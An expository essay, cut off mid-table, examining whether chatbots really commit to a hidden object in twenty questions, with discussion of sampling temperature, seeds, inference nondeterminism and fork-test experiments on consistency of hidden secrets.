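# Determinism and dispositional commitment as objections to the twenty-questions argument about chatbots

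## The twenty-questions argument and how a chatbot produces its answers

According to the twenty-questions argument, a chatbot that a user has told to think of an object and keep it secret never settles on one, even if it replies that it has one in mind. Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds put the argument forward in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, published in *Nature* in November 2023, as part of a wider account of how to describe such systems without treating them as people.

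In twenty questions, a host secretly thinks of an object, and a guesser tries to name it within twenty yes-or-no questions. Twenty answers are enough, in principle, to pick one object out of about a million, so for much of the game many objects fit everything the host has said. The rules require the host to keep the same object throughout. Switching to another object that also fits the earlier answers is cheating, although the guesser may have no way to notice.

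### The argument of 2023

Set out in steps, the argument runs as follows.

1. A person takes the part of the guesser and tells a chatbot to think of an object without saying what it is.
2. The chatbot answers the questions, and each answer is consistent with all the answers before it.
3. The guesser gives up and asks what the object was. The chatbot names one that fits every answer.
4. The guesser has the interface produce that last reply again, from the same conversation. Sometimes the chatbot now names a different object, which fits every answer just as well.
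5. A player who had really thought of an object at the start would not name a different one the second time.
6. So the chatbot had not thought of an object at the start.

Suppose the chatbot's answers have established that the object is man-made, is kept in a kitchen, fits in one hand and does not cut. It could still be a cup, a spoon or a whisk. The chatbot then says it was thinking of a cup, but when the user regenerates the reply, the answer changes to a whisk.

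Step 4 is the regeneration test, which asks for the same reply again from the same transcript (the text of the conversation so far) to see whether the named object changes. A changed object counts against an earlier choice, but an unchanged one is weak evidence for it, since a chatbot with a strong tendency to say "cup" would name a cup every time whether or not it had chosen one. Steps 1 to 4 describe behaviour that anyone with the right interface can look for. Step 5 makes the philosophical claim about what having thought of an object would involve, and a critic who accepts every observation can still reject it.

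Shanahan and colleagues describe a set of objects "in superposition" instead of a hidden choice. They borrow the term from quantum physics to mean a spread of possibilities. The set contains every object consistent with the answers so far. Each new answer removes some, and at the reveal the chatbot names one of those left.

The object in the game represents the character that a chatbot plays in conversation. According to the argument, the chatbot never commits to one well-defined character, just as it never commits to one object. Instead, it keeps a range of possible characters open, and the conversation gradually narrows that range.

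Shanahan and colleagues limit their argument in several ways. They focus on the base model, which is the network after its first training on a large body of text and before any further training (fine-tuning) on feedback about its replies. They say it is unclear how fine-tuning affects their picture. This makes their example a little awkward, since they introduce the game with ChatGPT, which is fine-tuned. They also take no position on whether the possible characters are explicitly represented inside the system.

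The most important concession is in a footnote. The chatbot could record a specific object in a monologue hidden from the user, or write the object in code in the visible conversation. Either would "easily" overcome the shortcoming. Both are stored choices, because the chatbot records the object before the questions begin and consults that record when it answers. The argument therefore applies to chatbots that have made no such record, and it leaves open whether anything other than a record could count as a choice.

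### Scores, probabilities and temperature

The core of a chatbot is a large language model, a neural network whose output depends on a very large set of fixed numbers called weights. The model works on tokens, which are words, parts of words and punctuation marks. Given a sequence of tokens w₁ … wₙ, it produces a probability for every token that might come next, P(wₙ₊₁ | w₁ … wₙ). The surrounding software draws one token from this next-token distribution, appends it to the sequence and runs the network again on the longer sequence, repeating these steps many times to produce a reply.

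The network's immediate output is a score z for each possible token, and a standard formula turns scores into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

So pᵢ is proportional to exp(zᵢ / T), and the sum in the denominator only makes the probabilities add up to one. T is the temperature, which the system's operator sets. At the reveal, for example, the reply so far is "I was thinking of a". For simplicity, we can treat each object as a single token and ignore all other tokens. Cup has a score of 2.0, spoon 1.0 and whisk 0.5.

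| Temperature | Cup | Spoon | Whisk |
|---|---|---|---|
| T = 2 | 0.48 | 0.29 | 0.23 |
| T = 1 | 0.63 | 0.23 | 0.14 |
| T = 0.5 | 0.84 | 0.11 | 0.04 |
| T approaching 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The scores are the same in every row, but lowering the temperature concentrates more of the probability on the highest-scoring object. The last row follows from the ratio between the probabilities of the two leading objects, cup and spoon. Spoon's probability divided by cup's is exp((1.0 − 2.0) / T), or exp(−1/T), which is 0.37 at T = 1, about 0.00005 at T = 0.1, and approaches zero as T does. The formula can't be evaluated at T = 0 because it divides by T, so software treats that setting as an instruction to emit the most probable token every time, which is called greedy decoding.

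At any temperature above zero, the software needs a random draw, which it normally takes from a pseudo-random generator that starts from a number called the seed. The regeneration test generates the last reply again from the same transcript with new draws. In the example at T = 1, two replies name the same object with probability 0.63² + 0.23² + 0.14², or about 0.47, so slightly more than half of all pairs disagree, compared with none under greedy decoding.

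How often the object changes thus depends on the temperature and on how strongly the scores favour one object. Fine-tuned models may heavily favour a few objects. Kocakir and Ugurdag (2026), in *Remembering a Number Without Revealing It*, cite earlier experiments in which language models that picked their own secrets tended strongly to pick the same ones. Such a chatbot could pass many rounds of the regeneration test just because it favours one object. The 2023 paper's argument requires only that the object sometimes changes.

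### What passes from one turn to the next

A human host remembers the object from one question to the next. Whether a chatbot can do the same depends on which parts of the system last from turn to turn, and on whether any of them could hold an object that has not appeared in the text.

The model's weights persist, but they do not change during a conversation. All users of the model share them, so they cannot record that the object in this game is a cup.

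The transcript also lasts. Anthropic's *Context windows*, a page of developer documentation, explains that at each turn the software feeds the whole conversation back into the network together with the new message. OpenAI tells developers that each request for text is "independent and stateless" and that they can create a conversation by sending the earlier messages again. To answer the ninth question, the network starts over with a longer text rather than resuming a computation that paused after the eighth.

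While processing a text, the network computes many intermediate numbers, called activations, for every token. Providers keep some of them in a key-value cache, sometimes from one turn to the next, to avoid recomputing them at each step. This cache holds no extra record of an object that the chatbot never wrote down. As Kocakir and Ugurdag explain, the cached numbers at each position are a function of the weights and the tokens up to that position. Chance enters only through the token that the software emits. If an operator wiped the cache and ran the transcript through the network again, the same numbers would come back, so the cache holds no information beyond what the tokens and weights already supply.

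The activations may well carry information about objects, but the cache cannot contain any fact about this game that someone with the weights and the transcript could not work out again. For example, when the network processes the instruction to think of something, its internal state may already lean towards cups, but the same text will produce the same lean at the same place on the next turn.

Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Can't Play Hangman*, give a formal definition of a system that works in this way. Write xₜ for the user's message at turn t, yₜ for the reply and Hₜ₋₁ for the conversation before that turn. The system draws its reply from a distribution that depends on those public texts and on nothing else:

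yₜ ~ π(· | Hₜ₋₁, xₜ)

Here π is the fixed rule that the weights and settings implement. Such a host is a transcript-only host, meaning its replies depend only on its fixed weights, the visible transcript and any random draws.

Such a host has to work out afresh at every turn which answers are consistent with its earlier ones. Step 2 of the argument assumes that it succeeds, but real systems often fail. Kocakir and Ugurdag played five games of Bulls-and-Cows against ChatGPT's voice mode in November 2026. In this game the host keeps a secret five-digit number and tells the guesser how many digits of each guess are right and how many of those are in the right place. The chatbot claimed to have picked a number in every game, but each time its answers became contradictory between the fourth turn and the seventh. In one game its first six answers left only one possible number, 73685, but when the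 guesser named it, the chatbot scored it as wrong.

Five games on one account are a small sample. Contradictions are also ambiguous evidence, because a host with a definite number in mind can still score a guess incorrectly. The regeneration test avoids this ambiguity because it can provide evidence that the chatbot had not chosen a number earlier, even when its answers contain no mistakes.

### Systems that keep hidden reasoning

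Many current models generate reasoning before each reply, and the user usually does not see all of it. This reasoning is close to the hidden monologue of the 2023 footnote, and a model could write "the object is a cup" there on the first turn. That would help on the second turn only if the software keeps the reasoning available to the model. OpenAI's *Reasoning models*, a guide for developers, describes conversations in which the messages carry over from step to step but the reasoning tokens do not, so a choice recorded only in the reasoning would be lost by the next question.

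Some newer systems keep earlier reasoning between turns. Anthropic lists Claude Opus 4.5 and later Opus models, along with several other recent models, as doing this by default, while its older models remove the reasoning. OpenAI lets developers pass earlier reasoning into later turns on models that support this, which it says include GPT-6. A chatbot with this feature is no longer a transcript-only host, because it can store its choice of object privately, but only if the model writes the object in its reasoning. When Baldelli and colleagues tested agents that retained all their private reasoning between turns, the agents could keep a secret consistently, which supports the footnote. The rest of the dispute is about chatbots with no such record.

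### Two objections

Shanahan has since explicitly attributed the range of possible characters to the random sampling of tokens, both in *Simulacra as Conscious Exotica* (2024) and in *Large Language Models*, an overview of this research. This invites the objection that an operator can switch the randomness off.

Another reply concerns the lack of memory. In a 2023 forum thread under the post *The idea that ChatGPT is simply “predicting” the next word*, one commenter argued that a system with no state beyond its tokens must build any plan from scratch at every step. Another replied that engineers routinely get lasting behaviour from systems that have no memory, and compared the generated text to a "cookie", the small piece of data that a web browser sends back to a website so that the site can resume an earlier session. On this view, the difference between remaking a plan at each step and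 keeping one is less clear than it seems.

Both objections come mostly from forum discussions, and neither belongs to an established school. The first is that with greedy decoding or a fixed seed, the weights and the text determine every answer in advance, so the chatbot is committed to its object after all. The second is that the chatbot can be committed to an object without having a record of it, if the network has a standing tendency to answer as that particular object requires. This tendency is called a dispositional commitment.

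## The view that greedy decoding or a fixed seed settles the answer in advance

Under greedy decoding, the regeneration test should return the same object every time, so it would no longer produce the evidence from 2023. Proponents of the determinism objection go further and argue that if only one object could have come out at the reveal, the chatbot was committed to that object all along.

Let p be the opening prompt and x₁ … xₙ the guesser's messages, ending with the request to reveal the object. The weights and the prompt determine the first reply. The prompt, that reply and the first question determine the second reply, and so on to the end. Under greedy decoding, therefore:

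object = F(p, x₁, …, xₙ)

F stands for the fixed network and the greedy rule, applied token after token. If the software samples from a seed s instead, the seed becomes one more input:

object = F(p, s, x₁, …, xₙ)

The version with a seed makes the objection much broader, because ordinary chatbots normally use seeds too. *The Files are in the Computer* (2024), a study of copyright and generative AI, states that the process is deterministic when the seed and prompt are the same. On this view, an ordinary chatbot is also a deterministic host, and the guesser just doesn't know its seed. The regeneration test changes the seed, so it compares two different hosts. If one names a cup and the other a whisk, that doesn't prove that neither had an object, just as it wouldn't if two human hosts gave different answers.

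The most ambitious form of the objection depends on when the software sets the seed. If the software uses one seed for the whole game, all the random numbers are fixed before the first question. If it picks a new seed for each reply, the random number that decides between cup and whisk may not exist until the guesser asks what the object is. *The Files are in the Computer* describes varying seeds as the apparent default in most generative AI services, so the objection fits a game specially set up with one seed better than an ordinary game.

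### What a fixed seed fixes

Even a single seed for the whole game does not pick an object by itself. In the earlier example at T = 1, the probabilities were 0.63 for cup, 0.23 for spoon and 0.14 for whisk. To sample from them, the software can divide the line from 0 to 1 into segments of those lengths, one per object, and draw a number on that line.

| Random draw | Object |
|---|---|
| 0 to 0.63 | Cup |
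| 0.63 to 0.86 | Spoon |
| 0.86 to 1 | Whisk |

Suppose, for simplicity, that each reply uses one draw, and that the next two numbers from the generator are 0.70 and 0.35. If the guesser asks for the reveal now, the software uses 0.70 and the chatbot names a spoon. In a replay from the same seed, the guesser asks one more question first. The answer to that question uses 0.70, so the reveal uses 0.35 and the chatbot names a cup.

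The object changes here even if the extra question leaves the three probabilities unchanged. In a real system each token uses a draw, so a longer answer can have the same effect as an extra question. Restarting the generator for every reply removes this source of variation, but the questions still affect the probabilities through the transcript. A fixed seed therefore fixes a list of draws, and the object depends on both that list and the conversation.

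### The forum exchange of February 2023

The objection slightly predates the paper it applies to. Bill Benzon published *The idea that ChatGPT is simply “predicting” the next word* on 19 February 2023 and cross-posted it to LessWrong, a forum where AI is often discussed. Shanahan and colleagues released the first version of their paper that May.

In a LessWrong comment, rif a. saurous proposed a game similar to twenty questions. A person tells ChatGPT to think of a number between 1 and 100 and to reply only "Ready", then asks yes-or-no questions about it. The commenter believed that ChatGPT would not have chosen a number when it replied "Ready". Even with the same seed and everything else deterministic, different sequences of questions could lead to different numbers.

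A second commenter, JBlack, suspected that this was right and doubted that ChatGPT could even answer consistently. JBlack thought a more capable model might do so, but would almost certainly not choose a number at "Ready", "even with temperature zero". At this stage neither commenter accepted the determinism objection, because both thought the questions would influence the number, and JBlack thought this was true even under greedy decoding.

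Then rif a. saurous changed the set-up so that the model would write both the questions and the answers, and asked whether it would now have chosen a number by the time it printed "Ready". JBlack again said no, but added in brackets, "though it does at temperature zero". The objection seems to go back to this aside, which JBlack did not develop.

The change matters because a human guesser supplies information from outside. At "Ready", the function F is fixed but most of its inputs are missing. One series of questions might lead to 38 and another to 71. When the model writes the questions too, each question is itself a function of the prompt and the text so far. Substituting those functions for x₁ … xₙ leaves:

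number = G(p)

With no outside input remaining, only one series of questions can follow, and it ends in one number. Someone with the weights and a second computer could work out that number while the first screen still showed "Ready". Above temperature zero, a fixed seed for the whole game has the same effect. JBlack had already distinguished games from stories in a similar way, on the grounds that a model writing a story receives no "further variable input" after the request, whereas each new message from a person can radically alter whatever plan the model has.

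The objection does not seem to have appeared in a published paper, though *Demystifying the oracle* (Tufino, 2026) comes close to inviting it. Tufino built a ten-question version of the game for physics students, with a slider for the temperature and a button that resubmits the same question with the same history. In one game, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash had said its object was man-made. Tufino then asked 16 times whether the object was relatively small, and the model answered yes 14 times and no twice. The original game had continued from a yes and ended with a lamp, but when Tufino continued from one of the noes, the game ended with a car.

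Tufino takes this variation as confirmation that the model has no fixed object. Someone who held the determinism objection would respond by lowering the temperature. If the 14 to 2 split reflects the real odds, they are 7 to 1 in favour of yes. Halving the temperature squares the odds to 49 to 1, and under greedy decoding the model always answers yes, so the car can no longer come up in this way. Sixteen samples give only a rough estimate of the odds, but a lower temperature is certain to shift them towards the likelier answer. The same network would therefore pass or fail Tufino's demonstration depending on the temperature.

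### Whether being determined is enough

The case that the outcome is settled in advance is strongest when the model writes both sides of the game. It is less clear that a settled outcome is a commitment.

One difficulty is that nothing special happens when the chatbot says "Ready". If the prompt and the weights determine the number, they did so before the network processed the prompt. They would also determine it if the prompt were in a file that nobody ever sent, and few people would say that the chatbot has thought of a number in that case. The objector could reply that a commitment begins only once the system runs. But then the commitment must consist in something the system does when it runs, and the objector still has to say what that is.

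Determinism also doesn't ensure that the host plays well. A host using greedy decoding could say that its object is soft, later say that the same object is made of steel, and finally name a cup. The prompt and the questions would determine each of those replies, including the contradiction. If determination were enough for commitment, this host would be as firmly committed to the cup as one that answered every question correctly. Yet commitment in twenty questions is supposed to explain why the answers fit the object. The determinism objection shows that a change of object at the reveal can be avoided, but it gives no reason to expect the earlier answers to fit the object named.

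### The reply that the distribution remains

Defenders of the 2023 argument can reply more directly that greedy decoding changes only what the software does with the network's output. The network still gives spoon and whisk the same probabilities as before, and the software discards them.

*Aside* (2025), a blogger's hands-on test of OpenAI's downloadable model gpt-oss-20b, shows these discarded probabilities. The blogger set the temperature to zero and had the software list the most likely tokens at every step. At one point the model's reasoning continued with "They", which had a probability of 59 per cent, while "So" had 12 per cent and "We" had 9 per cent. The network had computed probabilities for "So" and "We", but greedy decoding could not select either.

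Suppose two games run greedily with the same questions up to the last question, and the operator then raises the temperature to 1 in one of them, so the object at the reveal starts to vary. Up to that point, the network has performed the same computations on the same text in both games. Changing a setting at the end can't make the games differ in whether the network chose an object at the start.

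The objector might answer that the chatbot had settled on a cup in both games, and that chance made it report something else in one of them. This is coherent, but it treats the commitment as the network's tendency to answer "cup", which exists at any temperature. The objector has then switched to the view that a commitment is a disposition, and determinism no longer contributes to the argument.

The defender's reply faces a difficulty because Shanahan and colleagues define the simulator, the thing that plays the characters, as more than the network. It combines the base model with autoregressive sampling (drawing one token at a time and feeding it back in) and a suitable user interface. They call this simulator "non-deterministic" and describe sampling a token as collapsing a superposition. Greedy decoding replaces the sampling part, which by this definition changes the simulator. The branching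 tree of possible conversations shrinks to a single path for any given series of user messages, and it is hard to say in what sense other objects remain possible under the new simulator.

The defender could restrict the argument to chatbots that sample. This would still cover most ordinary use, but the lack of commitment would then depend on a software setting, which is a much less interesting result. It seems better to drop sampling from the definition and treat the superposition as a fact about the probabilities that the network computes. The regeneration test then becomes one way of estimating those probabilities, and is unnecessary for anyone who can read them directly. This definition also distinguishes a greedy host that gives "cup" a probability of 0.63 from one that gives it 0.9999, although both name a cup every time.

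Probabilities at the reveal still do not settle the main question, because they describe the network's output after all the questions have been asked. A host could in principle strongly favour one object at the start and lose that preference during the game.

### Temperature zero on real servers

The objection so far assumes that greedy decoding gives the same output every time it is run on the same prompt, but on commercial servers it often doesn't. The best-known demonstration is *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, which Horace He wrote for the AI company Thinking Machines Lab in September 2025.

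He asked a large open model from the Qwen family to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero, with 1,000 tokens per reply. The model produced 80 distinct replies, the most common of which appeared only 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the next token they diverged, with 992 giving Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and the other eight as "New York City".

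This happens because computers store these numbers with limited precision, so the order of addition can affect the result. If a program adds 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracts 10²⁰, it gets 0, because the 0.1 is lost in rounding. If it first subtracts 10²⁰ from itself and then adds 0.1, it gets 0.1. Servers process several users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch affects the order in which the chips add numbers, which produces tiny differences in the scores. These differences usually have no visible effect, but when two tokens are almost tied for the highest score, they can change which one ranks first.

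In the kitchen example, "cup" scores a full point higher than "spoon", so rounding is unlikely to change the object at the reveal. An earlier near-tie is a greater risk, because one different word changes the transcript that the network processes from then on. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that changing the batch size, the number of chips or the chip version can significantly alter greedy output. The problem is worst in reasoning models, where small early differences can grow into different chains of thought.

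Near-ties also explain why sampling at a very low temperature can differ from greedy decoding. In the test of gpt-oss-20b, "a" had a probability of 29.5 per cent at one step and "some" had 29.2 per cent. By the temperature formula, the software would choose "some" about 31 per cent of the time at T = 0.0098. With the seed set to 1, the blogger found that the output matched greedy decoding at a temperature of 0.0098022 but differed from it at 0.0098084, starting at this word.

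According to He, the server returns the same output when given exactly the same set of requests, and the variation comes from other people's requests, which change the size of the batch. The objector can therefore count those requests as inputs and insist that the object is still determined. But these inputs arrive from outside during the game. Even when the model writes both sides, the number may depend on how many strangers are using the server, which nothing about the chatbot at "Ready" fixes.

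Engineers can remove the dependence on batch size. Horace He rewrote the low-level arithmetic routines so that batch size no longer affected the order of addition, and all 1,000 replies about Feynman came out identical. The new routines were slower. In a separate test with a smaller model, a job that normally took 26 seconds took 42, even after the routines had been improved. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports reducing the average slowdown to about 34 per cent in SGLang, a program for running language models. It also introduces a seed for each request, which makes replies reproducible at temperatures above zero as well.

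Such slowdowns have limited the use of these methods. *LLM-42* (January 2026) describes deterministic operation as largely confined to debugging and verification. It gives the example of a server handling 11 requests at once, whose output fell from 931 tokens per second to about 415 when one request required determinism. *CoRun* (August 2026) reported a method that preserves determinism with 15 to 324 per cent more throughput than fixing the arithmetic for every batch size.

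Ordinary users often cannot control the necessary settings. Dai and Fan (2026), in *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models*, examined 205 models and found that 33 offered no control over temperature, including OpenAI's GPT-5 family and Anthropic's releases from Opus 4.7 onwards. Another 25 did not accept a seed. Even a temperature of zero did not guarantee repeatable results. Dai and Fan had Claude Sonnet 4.6 repeat a counting task five times at that setting, and whether it got each count right varied about as much as independent random draws would.

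A fixed seed is no more dependable on commercial services. According to OpenAI's developer guide *Advanced usage*, it makes outputs "(mostly) deterministic". Microsoft's *Reproducible output* warns that replies can vary even with the same seed and reported server configuration, and that longer replies tend to vary more. Rounding can change the result even when no tokens are nearly tied, because it can move the boundaries between their ranges on the line from 0 to 1. A draw of 0.70 is safely inside the range for spoon, but a draw of 0.6301 might select a cup on one run and a spoon on the next. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found that these shifts are negligible for probabilities close to 0 or 1 and significant for those between about 0.2 and 0.8, which include the probabilities of both cup and spoon in the example.

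None of this refutes the objection in principle, since anyone willing to accept the trade-offs can run a host whose outputs repeat exactly. But it does make determinism an odd account of commitment. On that view, an engineer could turn an uncommitted chatbot into a committed one by replacing the server's arithmetic routines, without changing the chatbot's weights or its tendency to favor cups over whisks.

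## Whether one object survives every line of questioning

The main reply to the determinism objection is that a host can be deterministic without being committed to one object. Determinism means that every sequence of questions leads to one object, which may differ between sequences. Commitment means that one object makes the host's answers true for every sequence. The two claims differ in the order of "every" and "one", just as "everyone has a mother" differs from "one woman is everyone's mother".

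Write q for a sequence of questions and o for an object, with ∀ for "for every" and ∃ for "there is". The two claims are then:

Determinism: ∀q ∃o (the game with questions q ends with o)

Commitment: ∃o ∀q (every answer in the game with questions q is true of o, and the reveal names o)

Greedy decoding guarantees the first claim, because the function F maps each sequence of questions to a single object. The second claim requires that F give the same object for every sequence and that the answers along the way fit that object. A host that said "cup" at every reveal, regardless of its earlier answers, would meet only the first of these two conditions.

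A host that meets the second claim has question-independence, meaning it would defend the same object whatever the guesser asked. A guesser takes this for granted in an ordinary game, where the questions are supposed to reveal the object without affecting which object it is.

### A host with four objects

A host can be fully deterministic and still lack question-independence. For example, a host might have four objects: a dog, a drum, an eagle and a violin. It answers yes to a question if at least one remaining object allows that answer, and no otherwise. If the guesser asks for the object, the host names the first one left in alphabetical order.

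| Questions asked | Answers | Objects left | Object named if asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | Dog, drum, eagle, violin | Dog |
| Is it alive? | Yes | Dog, eagle | Dog |
| Is it alive? Does it fly? | Yes, yes | Eagle | Eagle |
| Is it an instrument? | Yes | Drum, violin | Drum |
| Is it an instrument? Does it have strings? | Yes, yes | Violin | Violin |

Nothing here is random, so the regeneration test would return the same object every time. Within each game, every answer is true of the object named at the end. But no object is both alive and an instrument, so no single object fits the answers in both games. Each game's answers also rule out the dog, which the host would have named at the start.

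The guesser can also influence what the object is, which the rules of twenty questions don't allow. Someone who wants the object to be a violin can make it one by asking about instruments and strings.

The host becomes committed if its rule is changed so that it answers every question as the dog requires. It is as deterministic as before and still stores nothing, but no line of questioning changes the object. A host can also be committed without being deterministic. For example, it could draw an object at random before the first question and write it in a private note, so that the object depends on the draw but not on the questions. Determinism is therefore neither sufficient nor necessary for commitment.

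The guesser needs a fork test to expose the four-object host. This test copies a conversation at one point and asks each copy a different question. The host answers yes to "Is it alive?" in one copy and to "Is it an instrument?" in the other, so two copies are enough to show that it has no object. Showing that a host does have an object is much harder, because the claim covers every sequence of questions. Even with a list of only 20 questions, there are 116,280 ordered sequences of four. Experiments can only sample from these, so a failed fork test is stronger evidence than a passed one.

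### The case where the model asks its own questions

When the model writes both sides of the game under greedy decoding, q can take only one value. The two claims are then nearly equivalent, and the objector could say the host is committed to the number it will reach.

However, fixing the guesser's questions doesn't change the host's rule. If the four-object host plays against a guesser who always asks "Is it alive?" and then "Does it fly?", every game ends with the eagle. Under the same rule, a guesser who asked about instruments first would get a drum or a violin. Question-independence also concerns those other games, even if nobody plays them. If an objector excludes them, "commitment" describes the host and guesser together rather than the host itself.

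*When Does a Language Model Commit?* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studies when a model's preference for an answer becomes stable as it writes out its reasoning. If the model is stopped halfway and continues greedily, it always reaches the same answer, because the greedy run reproduces the text that the model had already written. The constant answer is "a consequence of determinism" and doesn't show that the model settled early.

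Instead, they measured the preference directly by comparing the probabilities of "yes" and "no" at each step. In Qwen3-4B, a small model, the preference stabilised on average 17 to 31 tokens before the answer appeared in the text, so a model can settle on an answer before writing it. But this happened within a single reply, with no guesser interrupting to ask a different question.

Shkolnikov (2026) applies similar reasoning to guessing games in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*. The request to reveal the object adds text that the network processes before it answers. Even a deterministic answer therefore reflects the network's state after the request, and doesn't by itself show that the network had chosen that object earlier.

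### Consistency within a single game

Many tests of twenty questions check each game separately, so they can't detect a host like the one with four objects. In *Multi-Turn Puzzles*, Badola, Simon and colleagues (2025) had models choose a secret noun from a list of 80 to 100 words and answer up to 20 questions about it. A model lost only if an answer contradicted an earlier one. Gemini 2.0 Pro stayed consistent in 95.5 per cent of games, the cheaper Gemini 2.0 Flash in 91.2 per cent and Flash-Lite in 82.5 per cent.

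The four-object host would score 100 per cent on this test, and a randomised version would be just as hard to detect. Kocakir and Ugurdag show that if a host picks a random secret consistent with its earlier answers each time it is asked a question, and answers accordingly, it produces the same distribution of transcripts as a host that picks one secret at random at the start and keeps it. High scores therefore show that a model can keep track of its earlier answers, but they don't show whether one object lies behind them.

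### Asking about every number

Huang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *On the Failure of Latent State Persistence in Large Language Models*, compared many branches that began with the same conversation. They told a model to think of a whole number from 1 to 10 without saying it, and followed this with a fixed acknowledgement that it had done so. They then asked in one branch whether the number was 1, in another whether it was 2, and so on up to 10. They tested 17 models and asked each question 200 times.

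The probabilities of "yes" must follow a simple rule if the host has really chosen a number. Suppose it chooses x before the question, the question has no effect on the choice, and the host answers truthfully. It then says yes to "Is it i?" exactly when x = i, so:

P(yes to "Is it i?") = P(x = i)

The host has chosen exactly one of the ten numbers, so adding up the right-hand side gives one. The left-hand side must therefore also add up to one:

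P(yes to 1) + P(yes to 2) + … + P(yes to 10) = 1

The two probabilities of yes still sum to one if the host chooses unevenly. If it picks seven 60 per cent of the time and three 40 per cent of the time, the probabilities are 0.6 and 0.4.

Under deterministic decoding, the host always gives the same answer to the same question, so each probability is either 0 or 1, and the sum is the number of options to which the host would say yes. A host that says no to all ten numbers has a sum of zero. The four-object host would say yes to "Is it the dog?", and also to the drum, the eagle and the violin, so its sum is four. Determinism therefore makes the sum a whole number, but that number need not be one.

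A sum of one is also not enough to show that the host chose a number. Suppose a host answers each question independently at random, saying yes with probability 0.1. The sum is one, but if the guesser forks a game into ten copies, the chance that the host says yes in exactly one copy is about 39 per cent. In about 35 per cent of games the host says no in every copy, and in the remaining 26 per cent the host says yes in at least two.

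A deterministic host with a sum of one avoids this problem, since it affirms exactly one number every time. But the test covers only one kind of question, asked at one point. The host might still answer yes to both "Is it seven?" and "Is it even?", or affirm seven at the start and four a few questions later.

### What the models did

For 11 of the 17 models, the sum was below 0.05. For seven of those, including GPT-4.1 and two versions of GPT-4o, it was exactly zero, because they never said yes in 2,000 conversations each. Huang and colleagues suggest that the models were estimating how likely a guess is to be right. Any particular number from 1 to 10 is probably wrong, so "no" is always the more plausible reply.

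These seven models are a problem for the determinism objection. All the tests in this group used a temperature of 1, but the answers were as regular as they would be under greedy decoding. Each of the ten questions had a settled answer, and together the answers ruled out every number the host could have had. The rule assumes honesty, so the host could still have picked a number and then lied about it, but nothing in the set-up gave it a reason to lie.

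The other six models had sums from 0.205 to 1.195. Three were fairly close to 1: Llama 3.1 8B at 0.980, the August 2024 version of GPT-4o at 1.085 and Llama 3.1 405B at 1.195. Huang and colleagues also tested that GPT-4o version at lower temperatures.

| Temperature | Yes to six | Yes to seven | Yes to eight | Sum over all ten numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.200 | 0.605 | 0.125 | 1.085 |
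| 0.7 | 0.225 | 0.765 | 0.090 | 1.245 |
| 0.4 | 0.165 | 0.860 | 0.040 | 1.095 |
| 0.1 | 0.085 | 0.895 | 0.005 | 0.985 |

At a temperature of 0.1, the sum is 0.985, with a standard error of about 0.03, so the model passes the test. Nearly all the probability is on seven. One would expect this from a host that usually thinks of seven and says yes to it and no to everything else.

Huang and colleagues conclude that the failure is architectural and has little to do with how the software picks tokens. They note that the sum for the August 2024 GPT-4o never falls to zero, as it does for other models. But their own standard is a sum of one, and this model met it at low temperature. A proponent of either objection could cite it as the kind of host they have in mind, with no stored choice but a steady tendency to answer as if it had chosen seven.

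The pass looks fragile, however. A host that had chosen a number would have a sum of one for any range, but this model's sum varied with the range. It was 2.18 for numbers from 1 to 3, so on average the model affirmed more than two of the three possible numbers. It was 1.6 for a range of five, 0.92 for seven and 2.025 for nine, and it fell almost to zero for ranges of 20 or more. The result for ten may be largely because people pick seven more often than any other number from 1 to 10, a habit that also shows up in the text that models learn from.

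### Contradictions in longer games

Huang and colleagues also tested whether a model's answers stay consistent through a long game. In their Yes-No Game, the model is asked to think of an object, and the guesser asks how it compares with other objects, such as whether it is heavier than an elephant. The questions cover volume, length, weight, density and hardness, with 60 reference objects. A game stops when no object fits all the answers or after 250 questions. In 200 games, GPT-4o mini lasted 41.43 questions on average and never reached 250. GPT-4o lasted 74.55 questions on average and reached 250 in 13.5 per cent of games.

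A contradiction in one game is stronger evidence than a difference between branches, because it means that no object fits even the answers to the questions the guesser actually asked. But as in Bulls-and-Cows, the contradiction may just be a mistake. To test whether such contradictions were mistakes, Huang and colleagues ran games in which they told GPT-4o the object at every step.

| What GPT-4o was given | Average questions before a contradiction | Games without a contradiction |
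|---|---|---|
| Nothing extra | 74.55 | 13.5% |
| The correct rankings | 55.34 | 3.0% |
| The object | 68.33 | 21.0% |
| The object and the rankings | 87.81 | 27.5% |

Even when given the object and the correct rankings, the model contradicted itself in almost three-quarters of games. Huang and colleagues take the improvement in the last row as evidence that the main problem is keeping a hidden object fixed. The figures support this only weakly, because supplying the object alone raised the share of games without a contradiction by 7.5 percentage points but shortened the average game. Most of the failures in this test seem to come from trouble with the comparisons.

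### Fork tests in Hangman and diagnosis

Baldelli and colleagues provide the most direct evidence on question-independence. They checked their theorem on the limits of transcript-only hosts by running fork tests on four open-weight models, which anyone can download: GPT-OSS 20B and 120B from OpenAI, and Qwen3 32B and 235B from Alibaba.

Each model played the host in two games. In Hangman, it had to think of a word, and the guesser tried letters. In the diagnosis game, it played a patient with a hidden condition, and the guesser asked about symptoms as a medical student might. A simple program played the guesser in 50 games for each combination of model, game and type of host, with the models sampled at a temperature of 0.3.

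After four turns, the experimenters copied the conversation. In one copy, they asked the host to reveal its secret. In each of five others, they asked whether the secret was a particular candidate. One of the five candidates was the secret revealed in the first copy, and the other four also fitted everything the host had said. A host counted as self-consistent if it said yes to the secret it had revealed and no to the other four.

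There are three ways to fail, apart from giving the secret away during the game. In the kitchen example, suppose that the host reveals a cup in the first copy. With three candidates, the possible patterns include these:

| Outcome | "Is it a cup?" | "Is it a spoon?" | "Is it a whisk?" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-consistent | Yes | No | No |
| Over-confirmation | Yes | No | Yes |
| State substitution | No | No | Yes |
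| All denial | No | No | No |

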